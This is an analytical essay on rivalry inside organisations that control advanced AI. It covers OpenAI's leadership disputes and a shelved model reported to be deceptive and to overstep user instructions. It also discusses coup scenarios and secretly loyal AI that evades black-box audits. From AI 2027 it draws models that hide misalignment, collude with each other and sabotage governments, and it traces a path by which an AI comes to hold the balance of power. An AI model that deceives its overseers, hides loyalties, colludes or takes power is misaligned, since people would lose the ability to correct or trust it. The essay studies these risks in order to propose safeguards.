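In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, supported the decision. In a simple model of purges, that majority would have been enough for the purge to succeed. But the board couldn't run the company without its staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days.

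The employees could make this threat only because another company had the money and computers to employ them. If one project held most of the power over AI, its staff would lack this leverage. That might help a board remove a leader, but it would also make the staff easier for a leader to ignore.

#### What the witnesses said

A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial in California in April 2026 and produced sworn evidence about the struggle. Sutskever testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His document setting out the evidence was 52 pages long. He had also talked "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about removing Altman.

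Newsday reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of setting executives against each other and of a "consistent pattern of lying". If the memo is accurate, Altman's executives were in much the same position as subordinates competing for a ruler's favour. But the memo also described a loss of trust and productivity, which suggests that the competition wasted effort, as sabotage did in the workplace experiments.

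Murati gave the most direct evidence about safety, testifying that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Altman had also failed to tell the board of directors about the decision to release ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

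Altman called himself honest, blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The main witnesses against him, Sutskever and Murati, had reasons to see events differently, since both had left OpenAI after the struggle and founded their own AI companies. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati.

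If her account is true, one insider concealed information from another and tried to avoid a safety check. The motive is less certain. OpenAI was competing with other companies, and a review could delay a release, so the external race is a plausible motive. Another possible motive is resentment of supervision, which would remain after the external race ended. Helen Toner, a former director, told the court that Altman had resisted the board's oversight, which gives the second explanation some support.

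#### Safety as an argument for control

Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman replied that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI, through either a controlling stake or a merger with his company Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman also said that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk's plan for AGI on safety grounds.

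Both men had an interest in discrediting the other. OpenAI said Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, was trying to harm a rival. Even so, a person can sincerely fear unsafe AI and conclude that they should control it themselves. If several insiders conclude this, a dispute about safety becomes a fight over who should be in charge, and each can see winning as a way to keep AI safe.

Much of today's external race began with such disputes. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed about how to develop AI safely. If a single project controlled advanced AI, its members could not leave to start a rival, so they would have to fight out, settle or suppress disagreements that now lead to new companies.

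Safety researchers also left after losing internal arguments. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems more capable than people, resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The dispute was over one company's budget, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but OpenAI needed those products to compete with other companies. Without that outside competition, Leike's team might have received more computing power, or the chips might have gone to another favoured project.

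### The model OpenAI did not release

Safety staff sometimes prevail. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

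Competition between companies was intense at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a company can act on internal objections while it has strong competitors. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

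The decision not to release GPT-6.1 may have been easier than it looks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is unclear whether anyone influential inside the company argued for releasing GPT-6.1. Researchers might find it harder to block a model that was obedient and profitable but failed a test whose meaning experts disputed.

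Refusing to release a model also does not stop people inside the company from using it. Jain said that development had to be safe "in the company" as well as when a model reached users. In a project with concentrated AI power, internal use could be the greater danger, because a faction could gain from a powerful model without having customers. It could use an unreleased system for research, computer security or the surveillance of colleagues. A safety office that controlled only public releases would have no authority over these uses.

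Jackson credits OpenAI with a good decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Murati's testimony gives a concrete reason for that view, since an internal safety board offers no protection if the chief executive can persuade colleagues that a model doesn't need its review. To create a check that covers internal use and that the project's head can neither waive nor misreport, inspectors would need their own access to the models and would have to report to someone outside the project.

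## Arguments and scenarios about a single group that controls advanced AI

People who want to seize power or escape oversight have always needed other people's help. Khrushchev and Malenkov had to find officers willing to arrest Beria, and OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out once the staff turned against the board. Advanced AI may reduce the need for such help, which could make rivalry inside a ruling group far more dangerous or let one member end it permanently.

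### Coups that need very few people

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways leaders could use advanced AI to seize power. The AI in these scenarios surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that openly obey one person. They could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later buys. Or they could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to outplan or hack everyone else.

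Each of these makes the others easier. An AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive can train secret loyalties into later models, and outsiders may be unable to detect those loyalties if they lack equally good AI.

Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But they think a leader could get AI that obeys almost blindly without an obvious power grab. In one of their examples, a project builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders, but managers object that this would harm productivity, so it will follow any legal order, which may well include training a secret loyalty into its successor.

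They also expect power to concentrate inside the leading project. Today many employees of an AI company can use its best models, including versions with few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, the company will probably restrict access, but a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, most human researchers will no longer need access. A few leaders might then command a vast AI workforce whose abilities nobody else knows, especially if those leaders tell it to underperform on tests.

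In Gan's model, the main benefit of a merger is that insiders who share one frontier gain nothing by hurrying. A project that officially has a single frontier would lose this benefit if its director used a model that the deputies had never seen, because the deputies would then have to guess how far ahead the director was.

In one invented example, an insider's attempt to keep dangerous AI away from people he distrusts leads to a coup. In 2030 the American government puts all frontier AI under Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

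The example illustrates how a coup could work, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. The analysis also deals mainly with a single plotter or group acting against everyone else, and less with what happens when several insiders expect a coup and each wants to move first.

### How hard a secret loyalty is to find

Secret loyalties vary in how much discretion they give the AI, from a model that takes one fixed action when given a password to one that looks for opportunities to help whoever it secretly serves in every conversation and decides for itself what to do. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) proposes a research programme on the whole range, because the only versions researchers have deliberately built so far are narrow.

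In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage users, in certain circumstances, to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. They tried five kinds of black-box audit, in which an auditor studies what a model writes but not its inner workings. At realistic levels of access, the audits could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew roughly what form it took. But Lamerton reports that monitoring the training data did reveal it.

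The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and the loyalty was deliberately narrow. Nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, which would be much more useful to a plotter. But the result shows that an inspector who can only question a finished model would struggle to find a carefully hidden loyalty.

Senior executives and technical leaders are the people best placed to hide a secret loyalty in an AI. Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that they have direct access to the training systems, can bypass security rules, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. He expects a plotter to have an automated AI researcher do the work, which would reduce the number of human witnesses. If ten people know about a plot and each has a 10 per cent chance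 of exposing it, the chance that somebody exposes it is 65 per cent. If only two people know, the chance is 19 per cent.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, offers the most concrete picture of rivals sharing control of advanced AI. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it develops AI far more capable than people. The forecast draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and one in which it slows down.

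In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives hears that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against them, and votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five competing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. (Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might use the same law to centralise AI development in reality.) The leaders of those companies get a place in the project in return for their cooperation. The enlarged committee has 10 to 20 members, about half executives and half officials, including the president.

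A few of these people fantasise about taking over the world, and others fear that a colleague will do it. Nobody acts at first. Some have scruples, and some worry that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AI would betray them. A plotter would also have to deceive the researchers who are trying to make the AI safe, even though the plotter's own life depends on them. The new models reason in plain English, so the methods that reveal misaligned thoughts would also reveal a hidden loyalty.

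The committee adopts rules that make plotting even harder. The full committee must approve any change to the document that describes how the models should behave. That document prohibits the models from helping anyone alter the goals of future models without approval. All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can also read the logs of every conversation with the models. Before a presidential election, members who support different candidates agree to give both major parties the same access to AI advice, partly because any of them could expose an unfair arrangement.

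In this story, internal rivalry makes people watch each other, but the pressure to hurry comes from outside. Some researchers beg for more time before the project relies on a new superhuman model, but the project presses on because DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is close behind. Judged by haste, secrecy and cuts to safety, the rivalry within the committee is barely a race.

But because DeepCent is close behind, the committee does not yet have concentrated AI power, and a common enemy may be helping to hold its members together. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect the balance to last. They think the committee must eventually either give up its power to democratic institutions or use AI to keep it, perhaps after purging some members. Because the AI could foresee this, they suspect that the decisive struggle would happen in 2028, out of public view. They find both outcomes plausible but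 don't describe the struggle, though it would reveal the most about an internal race.

The scenario shows why keeping work secret from outsiders can make a lab less safe. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases its expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. The larger team questions isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other, which exposes what the model has been hiding. Kokotajlo has argued separately that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical.

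### An adviser to one suspicious ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more worried about groups with a single ruler than about those run by a committee. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argues that autocrats most fear a subordinate they cannot control. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Harari says a dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a more powerful subordinate.

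Harari's *Nexus* (2024) suggests that an AI could seize power most easily by winning the favour of "some paranoid Tiberius". After the emperor Tiberius withdrew from Rome to the island of Capri in AD 26, Sejanus, who commanded the imperial guard, controlled who could reach him and so could shape what he believed about his own court. An AI that filtered a ruler's reports and messages would have similar power, and it would need to deceive only one person. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari contrasts this with the United States, where an AI that had manipulated the president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

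A divided committee falls somewhere between the two. An AI would have to persuade more people, but it could exploit their suspicion of each other by warning each faction that the others were plotting. Each faction would have reasons to believe the warning and keep it secret.

Sejanus's fate counts against the comparison. Ancient writers report that Tiberius's sister-in-law, Antonia, warned him of a conspiracy and that one of Sejanus's dependants betrayed Sejanus. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. Sejanus needed human accomplices, who could expose him. An AI might need none, though its copies could give it away under questioning, as Agent-4's do. A suspicious ruler might also distrust an AI adviser from the start. Harari's comparison identifies a weakness in one-man rule, but it can't show how often an AI would successfully exploit it.

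### From rivalry to loss of control

Forethought briefly describes how a human coup could end in loss of control. Plotters might use AI that they wrongly believe to be loyal, and their coup might succeed until the AI takes power for itself. Rivalry among insiders could lead a project to this outcome through the steps below. Some of these steps come from the works already described, and others are inferences from them.

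| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A faction fears that others will exclude it | Depicted in the scenarios by Forethought and in *AI 2027* |
| It builds or alters AI to serve itself | Argued by Forethought and Banerjee |
| It hides this from the auditors all factions share | Argued by Forethought; Lamerton and Roger tested a small version |
| Factions delegate more to AI to keep up | Argued by Forethought for armies and companies; inference for factions |
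| Faults in the AI go unreported | Inference |
| The AI's support decides who wins | Argued by Harari for a single ruler; inference for rival factions |

Suppose a division that trains new models hears that the director plans to replace its staff. Its head could protest or find allies on the committee. But the division is also the one most able to overtake all its colleagues at once, like the member who jumps past 12 in the purge example. If its head expects to be removed within a month, secretly altering the next model may look like the safest choice.

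A secret loyalty is useful only if it survives later training, so Banerjee expects a plotter to make it incorrigible, meaning resistant to correction. A faction that makes one disposition hard to remove may make others hard to remove too. This is an inference, and a method might protect the loyalty alone. If the inference is right, the faction weakens retraining, the project's main way of correcting a misaligned model, before anything else has gone wrong.

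The faction must also trust whatever does its secret work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to help design a successor that follows the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make the successor loyal to itself instead. A faction that gave a similar job to an automated researcher could not ask the project's safety team to check the result, so it might end up with a model that only appears loyal.

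Meanwhile, the other divisions notice that the training division is working faster and hand more of their own work to AI. Forethought expects this to happen between armies, which could rush to automate for fear of falling behind, even if people warn that automation makes a coup easier. No experiment has tested whether it also happens between factions of one organisation. If it does, fewer people will understand the work well enough to notice that something is wrong.

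Then an engineer in the training division discovers that the new model lies about which tasks it has completed. An honest report would bring investigators, who would examine the training records and might find the secret loyalty. The faction therefore has a reason to hide the fault and try to fix it with a handful of people. Chinese officials who had invented record harvests were in a similar position. The model may also know the faction's secret, which would make the faction reluctant to shut it down.

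At this stage the AI can hold the balance of power without being the strongest player. Suppose two factions each have a power of 4, and the AI systems they both depend on have a power of 3. If the factions saw the AI as a third player, they could combine their 8 against its 3 and remain evenly matched afterwards. But a faction that believes the AI is secretly loyal to it counts the AI's 3 as its own and thinks it has a majority of 7 to 4. If it is wrong and uses that supposed majority to expel its rival, it loses the only people who could have helped it restrain the AI. It still outweighs the AI by 4 to 3, but will lose that advantage if it delegates much more to the AI.

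*AI 2027* describes a version of this between countries. DeepCent's model secretly admits to its American counterpart that it is misaligned, and offers to betray China in return for resources in space. China's leaders trust their AI systems because the systems perform so well, but when protests break out in China around 2030, the systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them.

The whole path is much less likely than any one step. If the first of the six steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, and each later step had a 70 per cent chance of following the one before, all six would happen about 12 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these probabilities in a real project. Loss of control can also happen in a project without factions, for the reasons Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents.

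### How AI could end the rivalry or make it useful

The case that AI would prevent an internal race is equally serious. The simplest reason is that a leader could watch everyone. According to Spotmedia, Harari said that Romania's secret police under Ceaușescu had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but still could not follow everyone all the time. With cameras, phones and AI, far fewer people could do so. Forethought warns that a leader could also replace colleagues with AI, including the loyal supporters who helped in the takeover.

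A leader with no rivals inside the group could slow AI development for years without worrying that a deputy would exploit the delay. They might also stop preferring incompetent subordinates, since a capable AI that was truly loyal would pose no threat. For someone worried mainly about misaligned AI, this could be a gain, even though it would be bad for everyone's freedom.

One member of the group would find it difficult to take sole control, because colleagues who see that AI will soon make them dispensable have a reason to act first. The danger would be greatest between the time insiders realise that one of them could win and the time one of them does. That period might last only weeks if AI advances quickly. Afterwards, the leader would depend on AI more than any earlier ruler depended on an adviser, and nobody would be left to point out the AI's faults.

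AI might instead help rivals share power by letting them make binding promises, which members of a junta cannot do. *AI 2027* describes tools that could support firmer agreements between the United States and China, such as chips that report what they are computing and AI that detects lies. The two countries replace their chips in stages, at the same rate, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Factions in one project should find such agreements easier than two hostile states would, because they work in the same buildings and a hidden data centre is harder to build when colleagues control the budget.

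Relying on such tools has two problems. According to the scenario, politicians may resist lie detectors because they want to keep the ability to lie. Also in the scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems jointly design the AI that will enforce the treaty, and secretly make it enforce a bargain between themselves. Before factions let an AI guarantee their agreement, they need a method of checking it that no faction controls.

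Perhaps the strongest objection to the path is that rivals have a motive to inspect the shared model, because every faction wants to know whether it is secretly loyal to somebody else. Banerjee also thinks secret loyalties should be easier to catch than ordinary misalignment. A person has to tell an AI to install the loyalty, so the logs of people's conversations with AI may contain the evidence, and a plotter who is caught once is permanently exposed. The auditors also have a short list of suspects. For a committee of 20, they could test a model for favouritism towards each member and each of the 190 possible pairs.

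Factions might therefore fund more research into models' actual goals than a more cooperative group would, much as rivalry led the American armed services to look for faults in each other's missiles.

This works only if no faction controls both the training and the audits, because a faction that did would gain by weakening tests that all the others would want to strengthen. A model may also favour no member of the group and still have goals that no human chose, so a search that tests only for loyalty may stop too early. Rivals would have to look for such goals as well, even though finding them would not help any rival defeat the others.

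### Remedies that shrink the prize or expose the secret

A remedy can make an internal race less likely by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, or by making it harder to prepare in secret. Most proposed remedies do one much better than the other.

#### Shared access

Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with many people inside the project, with its auditors, and with more than one branch of government. People then have less reason to fear that a colleague has a better model, and so less reason to build one in private. Sharing does less to reduce the value of controlling the whole project, because whoever controls it could later cut off everyone else's access.

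Open logs like those the *AI 2027* committee uses would reveal anyone who asked the shared model for help with a plot. They would also reveal a member who asked how to remove a dangerous director lawfully, which might discourage people from using AI for legitimate opposition. Plotters could avoid the logs by talking in person or copying the model. Wider access to the model also gives more people a chance to steal or misuse it, so Forethought would allow the most powerful hacking abilities only under close supervision by several people.

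#### Audits for secret loyalties

Audits mainly reduce secrecy. Forethought says auditors should have access to a model's inner workings, its training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. Lamerton and Roger's results support the emphasis on training data. But a plotter can tamper with the auditing tools. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. Auditors therefore need tools that the project's trainers did not build.

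A merger makes secret loyalties in AI models harder to find. Banerjee is optimistic partly because different companies' models would not share the same secret loyalty, so they could check each other. A single project with one family of models loses this protection. An outside body could keep a separate audit model that is less capable than frontier models and so less useful for seizing power. It might miss a well-hidden loyalty, but it would provide some independent check without creating a second frontier for factions to race on.

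#### Joint approval of training runs

Requiring several factions to approve each training run makes leadership a smaller prize, because the leader can't change the models' goals alone, and makes secrecy harder, because anyone who wants a change has to explain it to rivals. But the rule can also block necessary safety corrections. If all 15 members of a committee have to agree, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of blocking a correction, at least one will block it 54 per cent of the time. A better rule might require unanimity for new goals but let a much smaller group order a return to an earlier, tested model.

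The rule would also have to cover small adjustments. Colleagues would probably notice a large training run because it uses so many chips, but a few dozen examples added late in training might be enough to plant a hidden trigger. A committee that reviewed only large runs could miss such a change.

#### Safe exit for losers

Giving people a safe way to leave power changes only the prize, meaning how much better it is to win than to lose. The race models suggest that people take fewer risks when losing leaves them with something. *AI 2027* adds a reason specific to AI, which is that some powerful people have done illegal or unethical things and may cling to control because they fear that superintelligent investigators would expose them. Offering such people immunity for past offences, along with money and personal protection, might persuade them to give up power. The offer would be unjust to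 their victims, and it should not extend to people caught plotting.

Losers can rely on the offer only as far as the other insiders can enforce it, so it works best while the factions still have to approve decisions jointly.

Timing affects all four remedies. Forethought argues that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would try to seize power only if they found themselves able to do it easily. It also points out that before anyone knows who will lead a project, even ambitious people have reason to support limits on its leader. Both are reasons to set the rules before the project has powerful AI, and before its factions know which of them the rules would restrain.

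The organisations behind both main scenarios would rather not have a single group in charge. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would reduce what insiders could gain by taking control of a project more than any rule inside the project could. It would also give several developers a reason to race each other, so the plan depends on whether governments or the developers can enforce the delay.
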